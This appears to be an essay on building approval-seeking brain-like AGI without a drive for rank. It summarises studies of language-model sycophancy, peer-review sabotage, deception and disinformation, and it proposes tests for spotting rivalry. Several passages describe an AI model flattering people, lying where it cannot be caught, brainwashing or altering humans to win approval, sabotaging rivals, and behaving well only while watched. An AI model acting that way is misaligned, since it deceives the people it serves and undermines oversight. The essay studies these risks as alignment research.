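This reply is good as far as motive goes, but it depends on whose feelings the AGI is attending to. Suppose F is 0.5 for everyone and the bully is in the room, crying about his punishment, with A = 3 and P = −2. His distress gives the AGI a reward of −3. A victim at home, with A = 1 and P = 2, gives it a reward of 1, so more than three such victims would have to benefit before the AGI gained by punishing him. People face the same problem, and *Social drives 1* warns that sympathy for one person can lead someone to harm another. But anger at the bully makes his tears easier to ignore,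 and this AGI would never be angry in that way. It would need to think about absent victims vividly enough to outweigh the bully's distress, or take pride in protecting them.

The AGI might also be easy to exploit. *Social drives 1* points out that anyone who cares about other people's feelings can be manipulated by someone who fakes them well. A woman whose brother keeps borrowing money with made-up sob stories may come to see him as an enemy, and then his tears stop working. The AGI could not protect itself by seeing someone as an enemy. It would have to recognise that the tears were fake, because its reward depends on how the other person seems to feel.

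A reader asked Byrnes whether it was wise to leave out so many human drives. He replied that if a single AGI came to control the future and didn't defer to people, anything missing from its values might be missing from that future forever. That could include laughter and love, which many people would miss, as well as spite, which few would.

### Comparison as information

Leaving comparison out of the reward could also seem to deprive the AGI of a useful way to judge its work. In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people compare themselves with others to evaluate their opinions and abilities when they have no objective measure. An AGI that translates letters might get polite thanks for every one and not learn that its translations are clumsy until it reads better ones.

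An AGI can compare its work with others' without getting a reward for doing better. Suppose an AGI translator sees that another translator's clients were delighted because the translator explained the jokes, so it starts explaining jokes too. The other translator's success affects what the AGI believes about translation, but the AGI's reward still depends only on its own clients' approval.

Developers of language models already use comparison to measure quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a separate reward model learns from their choices how to score answers. The reward model can then score a single answer without comparing it to others, so a good answer does not lose points because another is also good.

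Even subtracting other scores need not create rivalry. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) mentions group-relative policy optimization, a training method in which a model answers the same question several times. Training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. This resembles the relative reward with λ = 1, but each answer is written separately and cannot lower the others' scores, so an answer can do better only by raising its own score.

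If an agent's reward is the approval it receives minus a number b that it cannot change, subtracting b lowers the reward for every option by the same amount and doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent has a reason for sabotage only if it can lower b. When b is based on its peers' scores, a brain-like AGI that works alongside them and is still learning might well find a way to lower it, so it is safer to leave those scores out of the reward.

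Programmers could check whether the AGI's reward depends on comparison with its peers by changing a peer's score and seeing whether the reward changes. But a change would not always mean that it does. Suppose Hugh, whose approval the AGI wants, calls its report "good", and the AGI takes this to mean 5 on its scale of approval. If it then learns that Hugh called another report "superb", it may suspect that "good" was faint praise and lower its estimate to 3. Its reward falls by 2 because it now thinks Hugh approves of it less.

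To tell the difference, programmers could show the AGI that Hugh's opinion of its report really is 5. If its reward returns to 5, it was using the comparison only as information. If its reward stays lower, the comparison has become part of what it wants. Telling the AGI regularly and directly what people think of its work would also give it less reason to study other AGIs' scores for clues.

### Flattery and manipulation

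An AGI could meet every condition described so far and still seek approval in terrible ways. Language models already show a mild version of this problem, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that the term usually means adapting answers to please users even when those answers are flawed or wrong. It also says that researchers use the term loosely and have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalization.

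*Institutional AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as approval-seeking that models learn in training, and cites evidence that it can get worse with model size and more RLHF. Sycophancy is hard to notice because agreeable answers seem helpful. According to *Position* (2026), reassurance can turn into endorsement, as when a chatbot comforting a frightened user ends up confirming their delusions. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering.

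*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains how training can strengthen a model's habit of agreeing with users' mistakes. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers a model might give agree with a user's mistake, but 6 of the 10 highest-scoring answers do. Training the model to give more high-scoring answers will then make it agree with the mistake more often.

The cause is still in dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* challenges the common view that training on human preferences is mainly responsible, and notes that many researchers have repeated this view without testing it. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery. Whatever the cause, RLHF rewards a model for its answers, much as a button rewards a robot for its behaviour, so these results are only indirect evidence about an AGI with Approval Reward.

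Byrnes expects more dangerous forms of approval-seeking from a brain-like AGI. Suppose people ask it for a plan to keep future AIs under control. If it wants its answer to please them right away, it will try to write a convincing plan, which may not be correct. Experts disagree about such plans, so some must already believe in plans that would fail. If it wants people to be pleased in the long run, the danger is greater, because it could take control and brainwash them. It might even alter human brains to feel more adoration than any person has ever felt.

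An AGI can seek approval without seeking rank. If it wanted everyone to adore it, it might not mind if they adored another AGI just as much. Leaving comparison out of the reward function removes its reason to harm rivals, but it would still have a reason to deceive the people whose approval it wants.

An honest character might prevent this, but Byrnes is unsure whether honesty based on approval would survive a large difference in power. He considers both sides in an imaginary dialogue, where the pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AGI could devise lies that nobody would discover, so it might never picture getting caught.

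The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind. Yet he is willing to disagree with people in public, even if they think less of him, when he is sure he is right. So he seems to care about being honest and correct, not just about what people think of him. People can also care how Jesus or a cartoon hero would judge them, and they can't brainwash a cartoon hero into approving of them.

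One reader objected that when Byrnes feels sure he is right, he may also expect his peers to agree eventually, in which case he would still be relying on their future approval. Byrnes concludes that pride in one's own virtues can survive even extreme differences in power, but only if it develops in the right way.

### Person-first and desire-first pride

Byrnes describes two ways to become proud of a trait, which he treats as the ends of a spectrum. In the person-first route, someone admires certain people and takes up whatever those people value. A girl might become proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older girls at school are impressed by it. In the desire-first route, someone starts with something they love, as Bob did with wine, and comes to admire others who love it.

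The person-first route seems simplest for an AGI: programmers could choose someone who values honesty, such as Hugh, and make the AGI want his approval. But they could not control which of Hugh's reactions it learned from. Hugh might be pleased by an honest report, a joke, and a report that hid a mistake. He would show approval in all three cases, but only the first clearly involves honesty, so the AGI would learn to seek signs of approval.

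Byrnes expects this to produce "more of a conventional status drive", where "status" means admiration, and an AGI that is happy to lie, cheat and steal for approval. The AGI would be an unscrupulous version of Anna, with no need to outrank anyone.

Programmers could try to freeze the AGI's values after it had learned to please Hugh honestly but before it discovered deception. Byrnes doubts they would get the chance. An AGI learns partly by predicting what will happen next, and Hugh's immediate reaction depends on whether it seems honest. Seeming honest is therefore easier to learn than being honest, and the AGI would probably learn it first.

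Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. Programmers would make the AGI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding. This alone would not make it safe, since any capable agent has reasons to avoid confusion. But the AGI might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. Byrnes thinks this is how he came to care so much about honesty. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, whether or not they liked it.

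He thinks pride in ordinary helpfulness would not work as well. Most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who would rather agree to disagree, so an AGI that took its idea of helpfulness from them would still be inclined to flatter.

The weakest part of this plan is the step from wanting to understand things to wanting other people to understand them. A poker player hates being confused about the other players' cards but enjoys confusing them about his own. Admiration for honest people could make him want others to understand, but he may admire great bluffers instead.

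Byrnes thinks another mechanism may help too, the one that led an eight-year-old to assume that an adult would enjoy watching him beat a video game. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which a clever AGI would soon correct. He now suspects that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others interfere with each other, and that this could last even in an AGI that knew better. He is quite uncertain about the details, and he does not know whether the desire-first route would work in an AGI without human-like feelings. If not, programmers might have to give up labelling feelings through interpretability alone, and the problem of recognising spite would return.

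Even with the desire-first route, he would keep some desire for real people's approval in the AGI. The AGI is supposed to share what it learns with them, and he thinks wanting their approval has both good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, and bad ones. He does not know how to balance these motives.

Most of his evidence for the plan is his own personality, and he suspects he likes the plan partly because it is familiar. He admits that someone who knew a lot about AI but nothing about people would never propose anything so convoluted. It is his favourite plan for a brain-like AGI only because every alternative he can think of seems worse, and he expects it to fail. He would be surprised if copying human biology turned out to be the best way to build a safe AGI, and he wonders whether programmers could use interpretability to create the right kind of pride directly.

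His next project is to find out how differences in the strength of innate drives give adults different personalities. For example, he would like to know which settings in the reward function make some people want to know the truth and others want to hear something pleasant.

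## How competition for rank could return

Suppose programmers build a brain-like AGI whose reward for approval doesn't depend on how much approval others get. It starts out like Anna but could come to act like Ben, because programmers choose the reward function but not everything the AGI learns from it. Rivalry could return through the way people show admiration, shortages of attention and prizes, the standards people judge by, or the training method. Sometimes the AGI would compete only for something else it wanted and would stop when the contest ended, but sometimes it might come to want rank itself.

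### Deference as proof of admiration

In *Social status part 1/2*, Byrnes models a joint decision as an average of two people's preferences, weighted by how much each person leads. Alice values pizza at 3 and sushi at 4, while Beth values pizza at 5 and sushi at 2. If each leads 50 percent, pizza scores 4 and sushi 3, so they order pizza. If Alice leads 80 percent, pizza scores 3.4 and sushi 3.6, so they order sushi. The two shares must add up to 100 percent, so Alice can lead more only if Beth leads less.

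Leading is different from being admired, but Byrnes thinks it can be good evidence of admiration. If Zoe wants to talk about dinosaurs but lets him go on about trains, she is giving something up for him, which suggests that she admires him (or fears him). They can't both give this evidence at once. Byrnes offers this as one reason why people don't form a group and admire each other without limit. Another is that admiration loses its force once it is guaranteed. If Zoe will think he is great whatever he does, he has little at stake with her and looks for someone harder to impress.

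An AGI could learn to treat deference as a sign of approval. Suppose two AGIs plan deliveries together, and each has noticed that colleagues who respect it tend to adopt its plans. Each would take rejection of its plan as disapproval, and might resist the other's plan even when that plan was better. They would seem to be competing for rank, although each wanted only approval.

The conflict is milder than it might seem from the shares adding up to 100 percent. That total applies within one decision, and Zoe can have her dinosaurs tomorrow. Byrnes also points out that leading need not be zero-sum between people who share a goal. If both AGIs care only about parcels arriving on time, both get what they want whichever plan they use. Agents that want approval also have a reason to give way, because pushy people hurt others' feelings and get a bad reputation. Two people can even defer to each other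 so much that they do something neither wanted.

Job titles could give AGIs more reason to compete for deference. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate the sentiment of film reviews, look at each other's ratings and then revise their own. One copy had the title of senior expert and team leader, and the other was a junior trainee. The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59 percent of trials, and the senior in only 24 percent. The title lost this effect when Barkett gave it to a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and both partners deferred about 75 percent of the time.

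Barkett warns that status-seeking in AI systems could lead to deception, but a model's deference to titles does not show that it wants one. The risk for a brain-like AGI is less direct. It would have a reason to want a title if it had learned to treat deference as approval and worked among agents that deferred to titles.

Programmers could reduce this risk by giving the AGI better evidence of approval. During training, it could spend time with people who plainly think well of it but still overrule it, such as a manager who calls its plan excellent and then picks a cheaper one. It would then have less reason to take a rejected plan as an insult.

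### Scarce attention, credit and prizes

Byrnes imagines two eight-year-olds at recess. Joey has just read a book about trains and Billy one about dinosaurs. Each wants to see the other get excited about a new fact, so each keeps changing the subject. Neither wants to outrank the other, but only one can lead the conversation at a time. Reading the same book wouldn't have helped, because then neither could have told the other anything new.

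Even chances to be generous can be scarce. *Social status part 2/2* describes friends at a restaurant who fight over who gets to pay. None of them wants to spend the money, but each wants the good opinion that comes from paying, and whoever pays takes that chance away from the others.

Human attention could be much scarcer for AGIs than for people, because programmers can copy an AGI but can't copy the people whose approval it wants. Suppose 100 copies each write a daily report for Hugh, who has time to read 20. Eighty copies will get no praise that day, however good their reports are. A copy could improve its chances by writing a better report, but also by flattering Hugh or hiding the other copies' reports.

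How often agents choose sabotage can depend heavily on the rules. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated scientific conferences that accepted the top 27 percent of papers and had authors review their competitors' work. Simple numerical agents tried to maximise the number of their own papers accepted, an absolute reward, and ran a small risk of a ban if they reviewed dishonestly. When every author could submit three papers per round, the agents gave competitors unfairly low scores 10 percent of the time. This rose to 61 percent when authors with better past scores could submit more papers. Under that rule, a low score could also hold a rival back in later rounds.

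Weaker evidence suggests that shortages affect language models too. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents' odds of sending a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when they were low on stock. When other AI judges classified the messages, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. The agents might have misstated things to get supplies, or just checked their facts less carefully.

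The agents in the conference simulation had the same goal under both rules, so the obvious remedy is to change the rules. A company could credit everyone who contributed to a project and avoid basing next month's opportunities on this month's praise. It could also reward every copy of an AGI with the average approval across all copies, much as the team spirit setting did in Dota 2. A copy that buried another's report would then lose as much reward as if its own had been buried. But with 100 copies, a copy that earned 1 extra unit of approval would raise its own reward by only 0.01, so it would have little reason to work hard.

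### Admirers who compare

The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit argue in *The Economy of Esteem* (2004) that how much esteem people get depends on how their behavior compares with other people's, so honesty earns little esteem where everyone is honest. If all approval worked like this, removing comparison from the AGI's reward might achieve very little, because the people it wanted to please would still be comparing it with others.

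A small change to the earlier formulas shows how serious this is. Let qᵢ be how well agent i does its work, and suppose that an audience approves of it by this amount:

aᵢ = qᵢ − μ × (average q of the other n − 1 agents)

The weight μ (mu) works like λ in the relative reward, but it describes the audience instead of the agent. The group's total approval is (1 − μ) times the total quality of its work. At μ = 1 the total is always zero, so one agent can gain approval only if others lose it. At any lower value, all the agents can gain approval at once. If μ is 0.5 and three agents each improve the quality of their work from 4 to 8, each one's approval rises from 2 to 4.

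Everyone can therefore gain approval unless the audience cares only about comparison, and people don't seem to be like that. A patient can be grateful to a nurse without thinking about other nurses, and people can like one friend without thinking less of another. Admiration is probably more comparative than gratitude, but people can also compare a performance with a fixed standard, or with what anyone could do ten years ago. An AGI facing a rising standard would have to keep improving to stay admired, but it wouldn't need other AGIs to fail. So Brennan and Pettit's argument is a good reason to expect shared esteem to be rarer, but not to think it impossible.

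An audience that compares agents with each other can give them a reason for sabotage even if their rewards are absolute. With three agents, spoiling one rival's work by 3 raises the saboteur's approval by 1.5μ. An agent with an absolute reward would therefore give up 0.5 of its approval to do this whenever μ was above 1/3, the same threshold as for λ. It would look just like an agent with a relative reward, but it would stop the sabotage if the audience stopped comparing.

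One remedy is to have people judge each piece of work against stated criteria. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, tried something similar with four leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models debated in a group, and in some debates they were told that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model rated their writing for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggeration and personal attacks.

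When the task was a persuasive essay, the overall score for such behaviour rose from 0.27 in ordinary debates to 1.18 in the contests, while a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. The researchers then added a judge that assessed each proposal on criteria such as correctness and clarity and suggested improvements, and the behaviour score fell to 0.71. Some hostility remained, which isn't surprising because there was still only one winner. The judge also reduced the models' accuracy on difficult factual questions from 20 to 10 percent.

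### Training that compares

Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, reinforces whichever attempts score above their group's average. (It usually also divides by how spread out the scores are, which doesn't change which attempts are above average.)

Training that compares each copy of an AGI with the group average can encourage sabotage only if the copies can affect each other's scores. Suppose four copies would each score 5, but one loses 0.5 points by spreading a rumour about another. If the copies work separately, the rumour doesn't lower the other copy's score. The scores are then 4.5, 5, 5 and 5, with an average of 4.875. The copy that spread the rumour is 0.375 below average, so training discourages spreading rumours.

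Now suppose the copies work in the same office, and the rumour lowers its victim's score by 3. The scores are 4.5, 2, 5 and 5, with an average of 4.125. The copy that spread the rumour is 0.375 above average, while the other three average 0.125 below it. Training will make rumours more common, although they lower the group's total score.

The same thing happens in a group of any size. If rᵢ is the score of attempt i, then:

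rᵢ − (average of all n scores) = [(n − 1)/n] × [rᵢ − (average of the other n − 1 scores)]

The second bracket is the relative reward with λ = 1, so if attempt i can affect the others, training rewards it for making them do worse.

Developers could create a tournament of this kind without meaning to. Suppose a company releases ten versions of an AGI into the same market and keeps the one with the best reviews. No version's reward function refers to the others, but a version that happened to undermine its competitors would be more likely to be kept. The company could avoid this by testing the versions on separate groups of customers, where they couldn't interfere with each other, or by keeping every version that met a fixed standard.

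Training on contests can do other damage even when the contestants can't harm each other. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, 20 simulated audience members chose between them, and training reinforced the version most of them preferred. Neither version could make the other worse, so the model could learn to win only by making its text more appealing to the audience.

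Training made the models more appealing. When people compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, they chose the trained model's pitch 56 percent of the time. But the trained models also misled their audiences more, despite instructions to be truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 percent to as much as 4.79 percent, and the share of its sales pitches misrepresenting the product rose from 0.91 percent to as much as 1.43 percent. El and Zou measured five kinds of harm in each model, and nine of the ten rates went up. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78 percent to between 5.53 and 6.64 percent. The models behaved like an unscrupulous Anna, who would say almost anything to please the teacher but does nothing to Ben.

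A reward that depends partly on how agents compare with each other can also make them more cooperative, as it did for the inequity-averse agents that Edward Hughes and colleagues trained in 2018. Those agents were simple game-playing systems, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

### What current AI agents do to their rivals

Li and colleagues also ran their conferences with language models in place of the numerical agents. Each conference had fifty agents, including two alliances of five. Alliance members were told to maximise their alliance's accepted papers or, in one variation, to count only their own. The table shows how often reviewers gave a rival's paper an unfairly low score when they had the chance.

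| Model | Limit on submissions | Goal of alliance members | Sabotage by alliance members | Sabotage by other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Same for everyone | Alliance's papers | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Depends on past scores | Alliance's papers | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Same for everyone | Own papers only | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Same for everyone | Alliance's papers | 30% | 13% |
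| Qwen3.7-Flash | Depends on past scores | Alliance's papers | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Same for everyone | Own papers only | 26% | 15% |

Competition for places could explain the sabotage by reviewers outside the alliances. It could also explain why alliance members sabotaged more, since a place taken from an outsider might go to an ally. But that reason did not apply to members whose goal counted only their own papers, and they still sabotaged outsiders more than other reviewers did. Numerical agents with the same goal did not show this difference.

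Li and colleagues link this to earlier findings that language models favour their own group. It resembles treating outsiders as enemies more than wanting rank, because members usually gave their allies' papers the top score when they could, even though any ally who does well is also a competitor for first place.

Other models responded to the threat of elimination but not to their place in the standings. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post for upvotes. When the models had to hit a target to stay in the game, they chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often. In a separate tournament, each model could see how many upvotes the others had. Models in the top half chose harmful memes 37.2 percent of the time and those in the bottom half 37.8 percent, so falling behind seems to have made no difference. The memes didn't target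 the other models, though, so the study is little evidence of whether a model would sabotage a rival.

*The Energy Society* (2026) comes closest to testing whether agents will give something up to sabotage a rival. Agents earned energy by doing jobs, and could use a turn to impair a competitor instead. Sabotage required little beyond the lost turn, but the agents rarely chose it. They were less considerate in conversation. When each agent was working for itself, agents more often recommended moves that would make others collide, and sometimes asked for donations. Their reluctance to use sabotage is mild evidence against a strong rank motive, but an agent that wouldn't give up a whole turn to hurt a rival might have given up something smaller.

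The results of a points game that Ramamoorthy and colleagues gave to eight models seem to be evidence for the opposite. In one version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently took 4 points and left the other model 2, when they could have taken 5 and left it 7. With a single rival, the relative reward would produce this choice if λ were above 0.2. Claude's explanation mentioned both its lead and the benefit of letting both models gain points.

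Qwen-3-30B's sacrifice of four points is harder to explain by a wish for rank. It switched from an option that gave it 5 points and its opponent 7 to one that gave it 1 point and took 1 from its opponent. This put it two points ahead, but another option would have given it the same lead and three more points, with 4 for itself and 2 for its opponent. An agent with the relative reward and any λ below 1 would have preferred that option, so retaliation is the more likely explanation.

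Unlike a brain-like AGI, all these agents are language models that first learned by imitating human writing, which is full of envy and rivalry. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to respond to a statement about how hard it is to bear a more intelligent rival, its response described being surpassed as "infuriating", but this may just have matched the tone of the prompt.

Of the language models, only El and Zou's learned anything lasting from winning or losing. The others acted on the researchers' description of the contest in their instructions. A brain-like AGI would have its reward built in and would keep learning from it. It might start with less rivalry than a language model picks up from books, but hundreds of contests could teach it to enjoy winning.

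### Telling a learned wish for rank from competition for a prize

Suppose a company employs thirty AGI tutors and gives a monthly award to the one with the best reviews. The winner gets more pupils, and so more approval. One tutor starts hiding useful teaching notes from the others. It may only want the extra pupils, or it may have come to want first place for its own sake.

To find out, the company could cancel the award and then run the costly-sabotage test. It would offer the tutor a chance to give up 0.5 of its own approval to cut 3 from the approval of a colleague who has done it no harm. It should present the two as a pair, because a large group would dilute the effect on a relative reward. The tutor would then accept if λ were above about 0.17.

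The company should also repeat the test over several months, to give any habit time to fade. If the tutor loses interest in harming its colleague, the award was probably sustaining that desire. If the desire persists, something else must be rewarding it.

Competition for rank could return through pride. If the people the tutor admires think highly of winners, the tutor could imagine their approval whenever it came first, even without an award. It would then give up some real approval to get imagined approval. Programmers could make this less likely by making the tutor care most about approval from people who don't care much about rankings.

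An agent may also accept the offer by mistake. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that nine language models told lies that left both themselves and their group worse off, with average rates ranging from 3 to 14 percent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a four-player game in which several smaller models tended to punish whoever had contributed most. They did this from the first round, before they had any history with the other players, so it looks more like a reflex than retaliation. A model with 32 billion parameters tended to punish low contributors instead.

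To allow for this, the company should sometimes offer the tutor an option that leaves it 0.5 worse off and affects no one else. If the tutor accepts this option as often as it accepts the sabotage, the sabotage isn't evidence of rank-seeking.

A refusal could be even more misleading, because an AGI that wants approval has a good reason not to sabotage anyone while people are watching, whatever else it wants. Ben, too, would probably leave Anna's essay alone if the teacher were in the room. The company could try to convince the tutor that nobody would find out, but a clever AGI might not believe it.

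It may be better to look at what the AGI expects to find rewarding. A brain-like AGI would learn to predict this, and programmers might be able to read the prediction directly. They could have the tutor consider two situations that differ only in how much approval its colleague receives. If, long after the award had ended, the tutor predicted more reward when the colleague received less approval, it would have come to want either a higher rank or that colleague's failure. Programmers could tell which by repeating the comparison with a colleague the tutor had never met.
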